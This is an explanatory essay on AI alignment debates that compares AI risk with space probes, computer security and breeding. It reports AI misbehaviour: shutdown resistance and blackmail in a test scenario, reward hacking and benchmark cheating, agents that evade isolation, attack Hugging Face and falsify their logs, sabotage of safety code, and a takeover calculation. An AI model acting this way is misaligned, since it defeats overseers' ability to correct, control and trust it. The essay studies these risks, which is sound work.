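Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, complained that Yudkowsky often slides from "you have to get it right on the first critical try" to "you can't learn anything from experiments before it". *Irretrievability* separates the two claims. Yudkowsky writes that NASA learned a lot from earlier probes, but not enough to get Mars Observer to Mars. Several commenters concluded that the remaining disagreement is over how much of what developers learn from weaker systems will carry over. They noted that the essay's historical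 examples cannot settle this.

In a later essay, Carlsmith states the problem more carefully, as "generalization without room for mistakes". Developers have to use safe situations to produce an AI that also behaves well in dangerous ones, which they can't test directly because a failed test could be the catastrophe itself. The problem arises only if the AI has a real chance of causing an irreversible loss of control and if safety depends on its choosing not to. If other safeguards would stop the AI, developers can survive a failure and learn from it.

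Carlsmith doesn't think this is always hard. For example, he is quite confident that his best friend wouldn't kill him given the chance, although the friend has never had one. It is harder with AI, partly because developers may be unable to judge whether complicated behaviour is good, or to train a model to behave well even when they can judge it. They also can't create some situations in advance, such as a world in which someone has cured cancer. They have a poor understanding of the model's inner workings, and the model may be trying to mislead them.

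Unlike employers and space agencies, AI developers can also quickly run the same model through a huge number of safe situations, changing one detail at a time to see what difference it makes. Carlsmith thinks this could eventually give people more reason to trust an AI of roughly human ability not to seize power when it has the chance than to trust a human in the same position.

### A probe does not resist its own repair

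Mars Polar Lander could not detect tests and behave better in them than in a real landing. A commenter on *Irretrievability* imagined a space capsule whose software contains a setting that is always 1 in tests and 0 when astronauts are aboard. The setting affects many other calculations, and nobody can read the code. Developers are in much the same position with a model that can detect when they are testing it. In this respect, AI could be harder to get right than any probe, because even a long record of good test results might reveal little about how it behaves in real use.

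The difference also weakens the comparison. Probes are hard to repair mainly because they are far away, but a company that runs a model on its own computers does not have that problem. A model that accepts correction might even report faults that its developers had missed. The company could still lose control if someone stole the weights or if the model resisted. Soares's argument for expecting resistance does not depend on the comparison with probes. A system can usually pursue its goal better if it stays in operation, so a capable one has a reason to prevent people from switching it off.

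Developers could lose the ability to correct a system even if it never resisted them. Soares and several colleagues looked for a way to give a system one goal for normal operation and a second goal, suspending itself, when someone presses a button. They wanted operators to be able to switch between the goals without giving the system a reason to influence the switch. They also wanted the system to protect the button from any damage its normal work might cause.

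One attempt adjusted the scoring so that the system expected to score equally well whether or not anyone pressed the shutdown button. The system then had no reason to tamper with the button or to preserve it, so it would approve an update that deleted the button's code as useless. Its operators would lose control through a routine software change, much as Viking 1's operators did.

That result concerns systems with an explicit score, which current language models do not have. Developers train these models to accept correction, then have to judge whether the training worked by using tests that the model may detect.

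## Secure software: when something intelligent searches for the flaw

Random tests show how often a system fails, but they reveal little about how hard it would be for someone to make it fail on purpose. Suppose a program goes wrong on one input in a million. The chance that 10,000 random tests include at least one bad input is

1 − 0.999999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.01,

or about 1%. The testers would need about three million tests for a 95% chance of seeing the fault. But suppose the bad input is one particular combination of twenty on/off settings, of which there are about a million. An attacker who has read the code can enter it at the first attempt. Even an attacker who hasn't read it needs only about twenty attempts if the program's response reveals whether each setting is right.

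Users of a popular program will eventually run into a one-in-a-million fault, and its developers can then fix it, but other faults are far too rare to be found by chance. MIRI's *Security Mindset and Ordinary Paranoia* (2017), a fictional dialogue by Yudkowsky, describes a program that accepts a kilobyte of data at a time, which allows about 10²⁴⁰⁰ different inputs. Even if 10¹⁰⁰ of them cause trouble, a computer trying a billion random inputs a second would almost certainly not hit one before the end of the universe, but someone who understands the program may be able to construct one.

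AI systems now do this kind of search on a large scale. In April 2026 Anthropic gave selected organizations access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model that can find unknown flaws in software and work out how to exploit them. Help Net Security's article *Anthropic* reported in May that the company and its partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws. Anthropic had used the model to scan over 1,000 open-source projects, including many that the internet depends on. Everyday use of this software had not led anyone to fix the flaws.

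### How harmless flaws combine

Checking each weakness separately isn't enough for Soares's program with a dozen minor weaknesses, because they can combine in 4,083 ways, even ignoring order. If each weakness appears by chance in one session in a thousand, independently of the others, three particular weaknesses will coincide in one session in a billion, but an attacker can trigger all three together on purpose.

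*The Security Mindset and "Harmless Failures"*, a post from Princeton's technology policy centre, CITP, discusses oddities of this sort that do no damage by themselves. For example, some companies sent automatic emails from an address at donotreply.com, a domain they didn't own, and assumed replies would go nowhere. Then someone registered the domain and began receiving the replies, along with bounced messages. Some contained bank statements, and others contained information about military sites in Iraq.

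The companies could have avoided the problem by thinking carefully about what might arrive at that address, or by using an address they controlled, which would not have required that insight.

### Ordinary paranoia and deep security

In *The Security Mindset*, Schneier (2008) writes that security work requires thinking about "how things can be made to fail", whereas good engineering involves thinking about how to make things work. Schneier, a cryptographer, once opened a toy ant farm and found a card to send off for the ants. A friend was surprised that ants came by post, but Schneier was more interested to learn that the company would send live ants to any address a stranger wrote on the card.

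Some readers objected that good engineers think about failure all the time. Another reader replied that engineers mostly consider failures with no intelligence behind them, such as floods and lightning, while security professionals consider failures that someone causes on purpose. The reader added that natural failures are often far more common than malicious ones, so it can be wiser to listen to the engineer.

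Yudkowsky's dialogue divides the security mindset into two skills. "Ordinary paranoia" means imagining attacks and blocking them. The harder skill, "deep security", means finding a short argument that the system is safe and removing as many assumptions from that argument as possible.

An ordinarily paranoid programmer worries that an attacker will read the file of users' passwords, so they encrypt the file and hide the key elsewhere. But the computer can still recover every password, and an attacker may be able to make it do that. Hiding seven keys in seven places adds little, because anyone who has found the first two has probably found a way to read the whole disk.

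The deeper solution is to store a hash of each password instead of the password itself. A hash is the result of a calculation that is easy to do but practically impossible to reverse. When someone logs in, the computer repeats the calculation on whatever they typed and compares the results. However cleverly a thief gets hold of the file, they no longer get the passwords directly.

The thief could still guess, so the dialogue recommends writing down the remaining assumptions as plain facts. Two examples might be that every password has at least 50 bits of randomness, which means about 1.1 × 10¹⁵ equally likely possibilities, and that no attacker gets more than a trillion guesses. An attacker would then have at most about a 1 in 1,100 chance of finding a given password. The trillion-guess limit assumes one guess a second on each connection, fewer than 300,000 connections, and less than a month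 of trying, which together allow about 780 billion guesses.

Writing down the assumptions makes it easier to see which one might be false. An attacker who has copied the hashes can guess on a separate computer, where the limit of one guess a second doesn't apply. At ten billion guesses a second, that computer would try every possible password in about 31 hours. The defender then knows to require longer passwords or use a hash that takes longer to calculate.

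Yudkowsky wants to treat AI the same way. He once described a plan to measure how fast an AI system was improving, in case it made a breakthrough overnight with nobody watching. When someone he was talking to thought such rapid improvement unlikely, Yudkowsky replied that the system's safety shouldn't depend on anyone's guess about this. The program should suspend itself after a set amount of improvement and wait for a programmer to check it. On the same principle, it should need permission before using a new ability, so that safety doesn't depend on someone noticing the danger and objecting in time.

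He hoped eventually to replace "I believe my AGI won't want to kill anyone" with a factual statement about which networks a given training method can produce and why none of them would work out how to kill the programmers. Nobody has such an argument for a large language model.

The dialogue probably draws too sharp a line between the two skills. Its expert, Coral, thinks deep security may depend on an unusual talent, and says that people without the security mindset always fail to secure a complex system. PayPal's founders did not foresee the fraud they would face, yet the company succeeded largely because it learned to fight that fraud. This approach worked because PayPal could survive many small losses while it improved its defences, so it would be a poor way to guard against a loss that nobody could recover from.

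### An opponent or an extreme solution

The analogy between computer security and AI has two forms. In the more dramatic one, a misaligned AI is itself the attacker and looks for weaknesses in its makers' safeguards.

But a system searching for high scores can also find flaws without being hostile to anyone, and searching more thoroughly can make its results worse. Suppose it can choose among 1,000 plans. For 999 of them, the score accurately measures how useful the plan is, and none scores above 90. The other plan is useless but scores 100 because it exploits a mistake in the scoring. If the system picks one plan at random, it has a 0.1% chance of choosing the useless one. If it looks at 100 random plans and takes the one with the highest score, the chance is 10%, and if it looks at all 1,000, it is certain to choose the useless plan.

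Even very simple searches can find solutions their designers didn't intend. In the talk that the Future of Life Institute republished, Soares mentions an experiment in which Jon Bird and Paul Layzell used a basic evolutionary program to design an oscillator, a circuit that produces a regular signal. The winning design used tracks on the circuit board as a radio to pick up a signal from the test equipment and play it back, rather than oscillating by itself. Coral makes the general point in the dialogue: "What matters isn't so much the 'adversary' part as the optimization part."

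An AI system need not search in this way. The danger comes from pursuing a fixed score as far as possible. A system that is unsure what people want has a reason to avoid extreme plans, since they serve few goals well, and a system trained on human behaviour might also pick up human caution. So the example with 1,000 plans describes a risk of strong optimization, and experiments are needed to find out whether a particular model optimizes that strongly.

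### Does training have an adversary?

Quintin Pope rejects the comparison with security. In *My Objections to "We're All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"*, he points out that most people find the security mindset counterintuitive, and infers that most kinds of work don't require it. He adds that it would be a terrible way to raise children, and imagines a parenting book on how to prove that a child will have exactly the intended goals.

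Both points are inconclusive. Most work doesn't require knowledge of radiation either, but nuclear engineering does. Parents start with a child whose brain already has many human tendencies, so their success doesn't show that the same care would be enough for a new kind of mind.

Pope's main argument is stronger. A security measure that blocks 99% of new attacks will soon block almost none, because attackers learn to use the other 1%. A training method that gives an AI good values 99% of the time doesn't deteriorate like this, because nothing in the training process searches for the cases where it fails.

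Pope also considers it unreasonable to demand a system that nobody could manipulate. Extreme pain or starvation could make almost anyone act badly, but we don't conclude that everyone has bad values. He judges a system by whether it moves towards or away from situations that would corrupt it. When someone tricks ChatGPT into breaking its rules, the user searches for the flaw, and ChatGPT does not steer ordinary conversations towards its weak points.

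Pope accepts that users attack released models and that a misaligned AI would itself be an adversary. But he denies that a possible future misaligned AI makes today's research adversarial, because an AI that does not yet exist cannot interfere with the training that might prevent it.

One reply is that the trained system may search for flaws in its developers' work, even though training itself involves no adversary. Developers choose the rewards and data before they know what sort of system will result. If many of the available choices lead to a hostile system, developers have to look for flaws in their choice before they train on it.

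Another reply is that training is itself a search. It strengthens whatever earns a good score, so a check that catches 99% of bad behaviour can fail without anyone trying to defeat it. Suppose a model cheats on 10% of its attempts at a task, and a checker catches 99% of the cheating and gives it no reward. At first, only about 0.1% of the passing attempts involve cheating. But if undetected cheating scores better than honest work, so that each round of training doubles its frequency relative to honest work, more than half of the passing attempts involve cheating after ten rounds.

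In this example, the checker is no worse at recognizing the original cheats, but training has favoured the ones it misses. Pope's 99% argument therefore works for a method that shapes a model's values directly, but not for a check that the model can score higher by evading. The problem doesn't arise if honest work scores at least as well as undetected cheating.

Small risks also add up over many systems, as they do over several critical tries. If ten systems each have an independent 99% chance of good values, there is about a 10% chance that at least one has bad values. That risk could be unacceptable if a single bad system could cause a catastrophe.

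Pope thinks developers should avoid creating hostile systems rather than build defences that could withstand any intelligence, and says that Yudkowsky wants this too. Soares likewise called trying to outsmart arbitrarily intelligent adversaries "a losing game". But the two sides disagree about how easily training produces a system that isn't hostile. Pope thinks this is much easier than Yudkowsky does, partly because models learn from human data.

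### How models exploit scoring flaws

Researchers can now observe how often models engage in *reward hacking*, which means getting a better score by exploiting gaps in the measurement instead of doing what it was meant to reward. The survey *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) warns that the frequency depends heavily on the task and the test setup, and it does not conclude that larger models do it more.

A single model's rate of reward hacking can vary widely between benchmarks. In 2025 METR reported reward hacking in 30.4% of runs by OpenAI's o3 on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, but in only 0.7% on HCAST, a broader set of tasks. Luo, Luu and colleagues cite these figures in *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (2026) and note that the visibility of the scoring program may have contributed to the difference.

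*Open-Endedness Bench* (2026) found a similar pattern. No agent cheated on a set of competition mathematics problems, but auditors confirmed cheating in many runs on a test of using software functions. Where cheating was possible, models tended to exploit different weaknesses and cheated at different rates, from 0.1 instances per run for one GPT model to 1.6 for GLM-5.2. In *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026), the cheating rate ranged from zero for two Claude models to 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero.

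Luo and colleagues at Scale AI checked whether agents had passed several tests legitimately. On SWE-Bench Pro, a software engineering test, they counted a task as exploited if at least one passing attempt showed clear evidence of deliberate cheating that affected the result.

| Model | Passed tasks compared | Share exploited |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 49 | 24% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 49 | 73% |
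| Claude Fable 5.1 | 36 | 11% |
| GPT-5.1 | 104 | 2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 104 | 68% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96 | 0% |

The rise fits the claim that better searchers find more flaws, but the fall shows that greater capability does not make cheating inevitable. A small part of the fall occurs because the comparison includes only passed tasks, and the newest models failed some that earlier models passed by cheating. On the 36 tasks that both Fable models passed, Fable 5 cheated on 67% and Fable 5.1 on 11%. The test conditions also varied between models, so it is unclear how much of the fall came from training.

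Pope can cite the latest models as evidence that developers can reduce this behaviour without it immediately returning in another form. Someone with the security view would ask whether developers have removed the models' tendency to seek unearned passes or only the forms of it that researchers recognize. Luo and colleagues could count only cheating that left evidence.

The researchers' attempts to repair the tests also fit Yudkowsky's distinction. Many agents had found reference solutions they were not supposed to see. In one case, the researchers blocked the route an agent had used and confirmed that the same exploit no longer worked, but the solution was still available by another route. They had blocked one attack, but the test still relied on the assumption that agents couldn't reach the answer. After they closed off the information itself and ran new attempts, no agent in their three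 case studies reached it.

### What the Hugging Face agents wanted

In July 2026 OpenAI tested agents on ExploitGym, a set of tasks in which an agent must use a specified flaw to break into a program. Some tasks were impossible because the flaw did not allow a break-in. OpenAI meant to keep the agents isolated from one another, but about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate, and about 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

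Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) examined the incident for METR in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. They concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked, rather than to steal answers. Within hours of making contact, the agents had found a way to produce correct answers without doing the tasks. But they believed the scorer would also check how they had got those answers, and they looked for ways to trick or tamper with it. As far as the investigators know, OpenAI had not implemented that check.

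The agents' behaviour looks more like an extreme search for a score than a rebellion. An agent with an impossible task could pass only by cheating, so the better it searched, the more likely it was to find a way to cheat. In a summary with the same title, Greenblatt (2026) says that the agents only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans. The agents did try to make records of their own actions misleading, and they succeeded in parts of about 7% of the records examined, but only in small ways that were easy to notice.

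Whatever the agents wanted, Hugging Face still had to deal with hundreds of capable attackers. The agents combined their discoveries, and some risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the group. Together they reached goals that no agent could have reached alone. Their search for a better score had led them to work against safeguards, so the two routes from security to AI can overlap in practice.

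The incident also weakens the claim that training has no adversary. Greenblatt mentions that, according to OpenAI, agents had been using unauthorized message boards during training since May. A partly trained agent working on a long task can deliberately look for loopholes, even though the mathematics that adjusts its weights does not.

The evidence about the agents' motives is limited. The investigators inferred these motives largely from the reasoning the agents wrote while working. To analyse about 1,300 records, many of them extremely long, the investigators relied heavily on AI agents, which were often unreliable. They also looked almost entirely at one week. Most of the activity came from an unreleased OpenAI model, so the proportions may not apply to other models.

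### Can a proof replace the search?

Software engineers have one remedy that doesn't depend on outwitting an attacker. As Coral says in MIRI's dialogue, the attacker's intelligence doesn't matter if a system has no way to misbehave. Engineers use *formal verification* to try to rule out a particular kind of misbehaviour. They state a property in exact mathematical language, then prove that the program has it for every permitted input. A small program called a proof checker confirms each step of the proof.

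The checker makes it safe to use proofs written by an unreliable author, even if nobody understands how the author found them. Kleppmann (2025) argued in *Prediction* that language models are well suited to writing proofs because the checker rejects any invalid proof and the model can try again.

On 22 October 2026, Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* announced machine-checked proofs of security properties for 123 open-source libraries (collections of code that other programs use). Anthropic worked with the company Theorem, and Claude wrote the proofs and found bugs that people had missed for years. Verification had previously taken so much expert work that most projects couldn't attempt it.

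The proofs cover 239 test programs from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that looks for bugs by feeding software huge numbers of automatically generated inputs. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the proofs address whether each program finishes without crashing, misusing memory or failing one of its own internal checks. They apply to every input smaller than 64 megabytes. The number of such inputs has more than 150 million digits, so random testing could never cover a noticeable fraction of them.

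The guarantees hold for a mathematical model of a computer with a RISC-V processor running Linux. They don't cover inputs larger than the proofs allow for, faults in a real chip, or parts of a library that the test programs never use. An attacker can still look for flaws in those places. Within the stated limits, though, even an intelligent attacker can't find a flaw of the kind the proofs rule out, because none exists.

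These properties are useful partly because they apply to almost any program, but a program that turned every photograph into a black square could pass the same checks. To prove that a program does its job, engineers need a specification of the job. Klaus, Tolmach and Conejero (2026), in *A Rust-to-Lean Verification Pipeline with AI Provers*, verified cryptographic code using libraries of formal specifications, which supplied the mathematical statements to prove. Such specifications are possible because mathematicians have already defined what the cryptographic operations should produce.

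No comparable definition exists for "behave well". To prove that an assistant never deceives anyone, engineers would have to define deception precisely enough to distinguish a lie from a tactful omission or a line in a novel. They would also need a mathematical model of what users know and how an answer changes their beliefs. Soares made this point about the instruction "Do What I Mean", which people understand easily but cannot turn into exact code.

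Better proof-writing doesn't remove this difficulty, because a proof checker accepts a correct proof of a useless statement. If developers let a model write both the specification and the proof, and reward it for the number of programs it verifies, it could score well by choosing properties that are easy to prove. People would then have to check the specification, much as they now check whether a benchmark measures what it should.

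Verification could still strengthen the kind of outside controls Leveson's method calls for, such as programs that limit an AI system's permissions or keep agents apart. Engineers can state exactly what it means for one agent's data never to reach another. But, as with her method, someone has to think of the danger first. OpenAI's agents communicated through a shared service that, as METR's investigators understood it, wasn't explicitly designed to keep its users separate, so a proof that the service met its specification might not have prevented this.

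## Training on human data: does good behaviour have to be engineered?

A language model has already learned from an enormous amount of human writing before anyone trains it to be an assistant. Critics who think this spoils the engineering comparisons are making roughly this argument:

1. A rocket will not head for the Moon until someone works out a course for it.
2. Pretraining on human writing gives a model human concepts, such as honesty and harm, and human patterns of conduct.
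3. These shape what the model does, as well as what it knows.
4. So a model starts part of the way towards the behaviour its developers want, and failure is not its starting point.

Hardly anyone disputes the first two steps, and most of the disagreement is about the third. The fourth also depends on people writing mostly about the kind of conduct developers want. But human writing includes many swindlers and tyrants, and many fictional robots that turn on their makers.

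### How much human data narrows the possibilities

Yudkowsky pictures the space of possible minds as a giant sphere, with all of humanity in one tiny corner. Pope replies that the size of the sphere doesn't matter, because developers can't reach most of it. Only a few learning methods work well, and most of the available data is human text. He thinks the choice of method and data largely determines what the resulting mind is like.

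He cites two experiments. In one, researchers joined pieces of separately trained networks and the combination worked, which suggests that similarly trained networks represent things in similar ways. In the other, researchers trained an image classifier with nearly 30 million weights by adjusting only 40 numbers.

Even forty numbers with only ten settings each would allow 10⁴⁰ combinations. The experiments are also about how networks represent things, and an honest assistant and a dishonest one could represent the world in the same way but use that knowledge differently. So the experiments support the second step of the argument better than the third.

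Pope's other argument, which bears directly on the third step, is that progress in giving models a behaviour roughly follows the number of examples of it in the data. One of Yudkowsky's hypothetical tasks for an AI is to copy a strawberry, cell by cell, without destroying the world. Nobody has done this, so the data contains no examples of it, but it does contain huge numbers of examples of people following instructions, doing research and avoiding needless damage. Pope would train an AI on those broader aims and then direct it to copy the strawberry, with people supervising each step.

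If he is right, Soares's diamond test is misleading, because a single-minded devotion to making diamond would be harder to instil than ordinary decency, even though it is much easier to describe. But while human writing includes many examples of ordinary decency, such as people turning down bribes, it has no true accounts of the situations that matter most for safety, such as an AI that could have seized power and chose not to.

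### Adjusting the network directly

In late 2023 Pope and Nora Belrose, another AI researcher, published the essay *AI is easy to control*. They mainly argue that developers have far more control over a network than parents have over a child, because developers can change the network itself. Byrnes (2023), who is much more pessimistic, reports in *Thoughts on "AI is easy to control" by Pope & Belrose* that they put the risk of human extinction from AI at about 1%.

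During training, a program calculates how the error would change if each weight were slightly larger. It then applies a simple rule:

new weight = old weight − step size × slope,

where the slope is how fast the error rises as the weight rises. With a slope of 0.2 and a step size of 0.1, the program lowers the weight by 0.02. It does this for billions of weights at once, again and again. A parent can only talk, praise and punish, and hope that the child's brain changes in the right way. Belrose and Pope call the direct method "white-box" optimization. They infer that a secret plot would be hard for a network to keep, because training tends to turn circuitry that doesn't help with the task into circuitry that does.

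Developers also control everything the network receives as input. In a comment on Byrnes's post, Belrose adds that developers can stop its reasoning at any time, make it explain itself, and go back to an earlier version.

Soares answered in *Quick takes on "AI is easy to control"* (2023) that there is "a huge gap between having the weights and understanding what's going on". He expected researchers to understand networks eventually, but feared they would learn to make AI more capable well before they learned to align it. Pope replied that Soares had missed the point, because the training rule works even if nobody understands the network.

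That is true, but it means that developers directly control only the score. Sam Marks, an alignment researcher, illustrated the problem in a comment on Byrnes's post. Suppose that in every training example, a person is happy with an answer exactly when they press a thumbs-up button. A model that aims to make people happy and a model that aims to get the button pressed will receive identical scores. More examples of the same kind can't separate the two aims, so the outcome depends on which one the network learns more readily, and Marks didn't think that was obvious. *Some quick thoughts on "AI is easy to control"* makes a related objection, that being able to read and change the weights doesn't give anyone control over what an AI thinks about.

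Three years later, developers still can't read a model's aims from its weights. Jack Lindsey, who works on interpretability (the study of networks' inner workings) at Anthropic, describes a growing need for forensic investigations into why models misbehaved. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026), he says his team used to focus mainly on fully explaining how networks work, but has moved towards research that can help with safety within 18 months. One reason is that models now do more of their thinking without writing it down. Belrose's suggestion that developers can make an AI explain itself is less useful if the written reasoning leaves out what matters. But the team is responding by inspecting the model's internal activity directly, which is only possible because developers have the access that Belrose and Pope described.

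### Systems that people grow

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* describes modern AI as grown rather than crafted. AI developers choose the data and the training method, but nobody designs the billions of weights that result, whereas rocket engineers choose every valve and can say what it is for. Yudkowsky and Soares therefore think the rocket comparison makes AI look safer than it is, since rockets still explode even though their builders understand them far better than AI developers understand AI.

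Not knowing how a system works makes the result harder to predict or guarantee, but it doesn't make a bad result likely. After a rocket explodes, engineers can often trace the fault to one part and replace it, while a developer whose model has lied may be unable to tell which of its weights were responsible. But farmers reliably grew wheat for thousands of years without knowing how a plant makes grain.

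If AI systems are grown, living things may be better comparisons than machines. Optimists often compare training to raising a child, which parents usually manage without the tools that Belrose and Pope list.

But parents have help from children's innate drives to be sociable. Seth Herd, another alignment researcher, pointed out in a comment on Byrnes's post that some people become sociopaths after a normal upbringing, so upbringing doesn't seem to be enough. Evolution also shaped those drives to work in an ordinary human childhood, so they might not produce the same result elsewhere. Marks added that people learn to cooperate partly because they grow up among others of similar ability. By the same logic, an AI system that mostly interacts with other AI systems might learn to care about them instead of us.

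A language model doesn't have human drives or a human childhood, but it learns from the writing of people who had both. Only experiments can show how well learning from that writing substitutes for having them.

Soares prefers a comparison with breeding. Squirrels bred to be good at reproducing would do very well, and none would invent birth control. But no squirrel is clever enough to invent it, so we can't infer from their behaviour what much smarter squirrels would do. Humans, who are smarter, did invent it.

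Pope thinks we can learn "roughly nothing" from evolution about how hard it is to align AI. Natural selection could shape people's values only indirectly, through the brain's learning and reward systems, and our ancestors had no concept of genetic fitness to value. He compares this to trying to land a plane at a particular airport by choosing only the shape of its fuselage at takeoff. AI training, by contrast, adjusts the network's decisions directly, when the network already has a concept of human values.

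Pope also analyses a favourite example of Yudkowsky's, the human taste for ice cream. He argues that people start wanting ice cream because they eat some and the brain's reward system responds, making them more inclined to eat it again, not because the world has changed. Without the reward, the craving wouldn't develop. He concludes that developers should avoid rewarding an AI for bad actions, but grants that this isn't easy, since they often use learned scoring systems whose exact behaviour they don't know.

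Breeders, unlike natural selection, can choose the trait they want. In 1959 the Soviet geneticist Dmitri Belyaev began breeding silver foxes only for tameness towards people. His colleague Lyudmila Trut reported in 1999 that the share of pups in the friendliest class had grown from 18% in the tenth generation to between 70% and 80%. These foxes whimpered for attention and licked the experimenters. The breeders had changed the animals' disposition without understanding the fox brain. The foxes also developed floppy ears and patchy coats, which nobody had selected for. Similarly, AI developers can change a model's behaviour without understanding its inner workings, and training on one behaviour can change others they never considered.

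### Knowing what people value

Soares says he never doubted that an AI could work out what people want, and that the hard part is getting it to care. To explain why human data might not help, he imagines training an AI on a huge record of the mathematician John von Neumann's thoughts so that it thinks like him. The AI might copy him perfectly and then reason, as von Neumann would in its place, that it isn't human, that strange beings are trying to use it, and that it should work out its own motives before helping them. So an AI could learn to think like a person and still reach quite different conclusions because its motives are different.

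Pope replied that his and Belrose's argument was about the order in which a model learns things. They think human values are easy to learn and easy to connect to decisions, so a model will become aligned before it is capable enough to destroy civilization. This does answer the distinction between knowing human values and caring about them, but learning values early doesn't guarantee that they will last. Later training can change them, and a more capable model can find options where what people want differs from what earned a good score.

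Carlsmith takes a middle position. He reduces the book's case to a short argument. Current methods produce a tangle of strange drives that happened to earn rewards in training. A system with such drives would most want a world that people would find worthless. A superintelligence could get what it wants, so it would create that world.

Carlsmith isn't sure about the first premise. Models learn early on what "helpful", "harmless" and "honest" mean, which makes these ideas more likely to guide their behaviour. When models have deceived people or resisted being shut down, they have mostly done so for recognizable reasons, such as finishing a task, being helpful or playing a character. In 2025 he knew of no especially worrying case of a model going rogue in pursuit of a truly alien long-term goal. Still, he finds some models' written reasoning creepy, and thinks it quite plausible that their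 motives are strange.

The book argues that at least one of an AI's many drives will probably be open-ended, so the AI will always see some benefit in having more resources. Carlsmith's main disagreement is that an AI could see some benefit in taking over the world without deciding to try, because it may also be averse to the methods it would have to use or to the consequences of failing.

A simple calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose an AI values a successful takeover at 1 and a failed attempt at −10, compared with carrying on as it is. If it has an 80% chance of success, the attempt is worth

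0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 10 = −1.2,

so it won't try. It would try only if its chance of success were above about 91%, and any dislike of the methods themselves would raise that figure. The book's argument works best if a takeover would be nearly free. That might be true of a vastly superior intelligence, but it is much less plausible for the systems that come before it.

Carlsmith cares most about motives to refuse certain actions rather than to prevent certain results. An honest person won't lie today even if telling the truth will lead them to tell five lies later, because they aren't trying to minimize the number of lies in the world. Similarly, an AI could reject an action because it involves resisting shutdown, without calculating whether resisting now would make it more obedient in the long run. Its idea of "resisting" could differ from ours in unusual cases, as long as those cases weren't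 dangerous.

This makes the human-data argument easier to defend, because training no longer has to produce a human mind. But Carlsmith admits that strange motives are harder for people to predict. Some AI systems will also need both the refusals and a determined pursuit of long-term results. An AI told to make money without breaking the law would make more if it broke the law and got away with it. The better it is at finding ways to make money, the more often it will have to refuse illegal ones.

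### Small lessons with broad effects

If human concepts do shape what a model does, training it on one kind of conduct should affect other kinds, as it might with a person. Jan Betley and colleagues found a striking case of this in 2025. They fine-tuned GPT-4o, a finished OpenAI model, by training it further on 6,000 examples in which a user asks for help with code and the assistant supplies code with security holes without mentioning them.

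The examples contained nothing about ethics or AI. When the researchers later asked the model open questions on unrelated subjects, it sometimes said that AI should enslave humans, or gave dangerous advice. It did so about 20% of the time on eight selected questions, and about 6% of the time on a wider set they had chosen in advance. The original model almost never gave such answers. Researchers call this effect emergent misalignment.

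A control experiment suggests why the broader misbehaviour happened. The researchers trained another copy of the model on the same insecure code, but changed the requests so that the user wanted it for a computer security class. That copy showed almost no broader misbehaviour. Since only the requests had changed, the difference came from what writing the code implied about the assistant. Someone who secretly gives a stranger dangerous code is probably malicious, unlike someone who provides it for a lesson.

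*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) offers a general account that fits this result. A model learns to simulate many characters during pretraining, and post-training brings out and refines one of them, the Assistant. On this view, fine-tuning on bad code makes a malicious character more likely, and the model then shows that character's other traits too.

The effect is uneven and depends partly on the model's earlier training. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) used a model's internal activity on particular questions before narrow fine-tuning to partly predict how badly it would answer them afterwards. Even activity from the pretrained model, before it had become an assistant, helped predict this.

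These results support the third step of the human-data argument, since human concepts clearly affect how models behave. They also count against the fourth step. If 6,000 examples can bring out a malicious character, pretraining must have made that character easily available. Anthropic says human-like behaviour appears to be the default in its models, rather than something developers must work to instil. But developers don't always want human-like behaviour. For example, Claude once promised to deliver snacks to Anthropic's staff in person, wearing a blazer and tie, as a human might, although it has no body.

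### Rewarding a bad action by accident

Betley and colleagues chose their bad examples on purpose. In November 2025, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic studied one way similar harm could arise in ordinary development. They used reinforcement learning, a kind of post-training in which a model attempts a task many times and training strengthens the behaviour that scores well.

The researchers began with a pretrained model and added documents describing ways to cheat on programming tests, such as making a program exit early so that the tests appear to pass. They then trained the model on real coding tasks from Anthropic's own development that they knew were vulnerable to such tricks. The model learned to cheat, as they expected, and at about the same point it began to misbehave in many tests unrelated to cheating at code.

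When simply asked about its goals, the model reasoned deceptively in about half of its responses, for example by planning to appear aligned while hiding other aims. In another test, researchers asked it to work on code for a safety project that would detect this kind of cheating, and it tried to sabotage the code 12% of the time. Standard safety training with chat-style requests made it behave well in conversations, but much of the misbehaviour remained when it worked as an agent.

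The researchers could prevent most of the spread with a single line of text. When the training instructions said that cheating was acceptable in this setting, the model still cheated more than 99% of the time, but its broader misbehaviour fell by 75% to 90%. This matches the control experiment with the security class, since doing what the instructions allow isn't a sign of bad character in the way that breaking a rule is.

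The study supports Pope's explanation of ice cream. The model acquired a bad tendency because training rewarded a bad action, and developers might avoid the problem by not rewarding it. But the developers of real coding tasks had unintentionally made the tricks possible, and the harm went well beyond the tricks. In this case human data made a small mistake worse, because people associate cheating with other kinds of bad conduct. A system without human concepts might have learned only to cheat at programming.

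### Why Claude resorted to blackmail

Anthropic had already seen its assistants misbehave without any deliberately bad training. In 2025 it tested models from several companies in a fictional scenario in which an AI agent learns that an engineer is having an affair and is about to shut it down. Some models, including Claude Opus 4, often tried to blackmail him.

Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) concluded in *Teaching Claude Why* that the main cause of the blackmail was a gap in Claude's safety training, rather than accidental encouragement from that training or a side effect of training for other abilities. Nearly all of the safety training had consisted of conversations, while the scenario involved an agent using tools. With little guidance from its safety training, the model seemed to treat the scenario as the opening of a dramatic story and behave as an AI in such a story would. In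 a similar test, it misbehaved more when the scenario called the AI by a name other than Claude.

The researchers then tried several remedies on Claude Sonnet 4. The rates below are averages over three tests that gave the model an incentive to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. Tokens are the pieces of text a model processes, usually words or parts of words.

| Extra training | Amount of text | Rate of misbehaviour |
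|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Examples of an AI resisting similar temptations | 30 million tokens | 15% |
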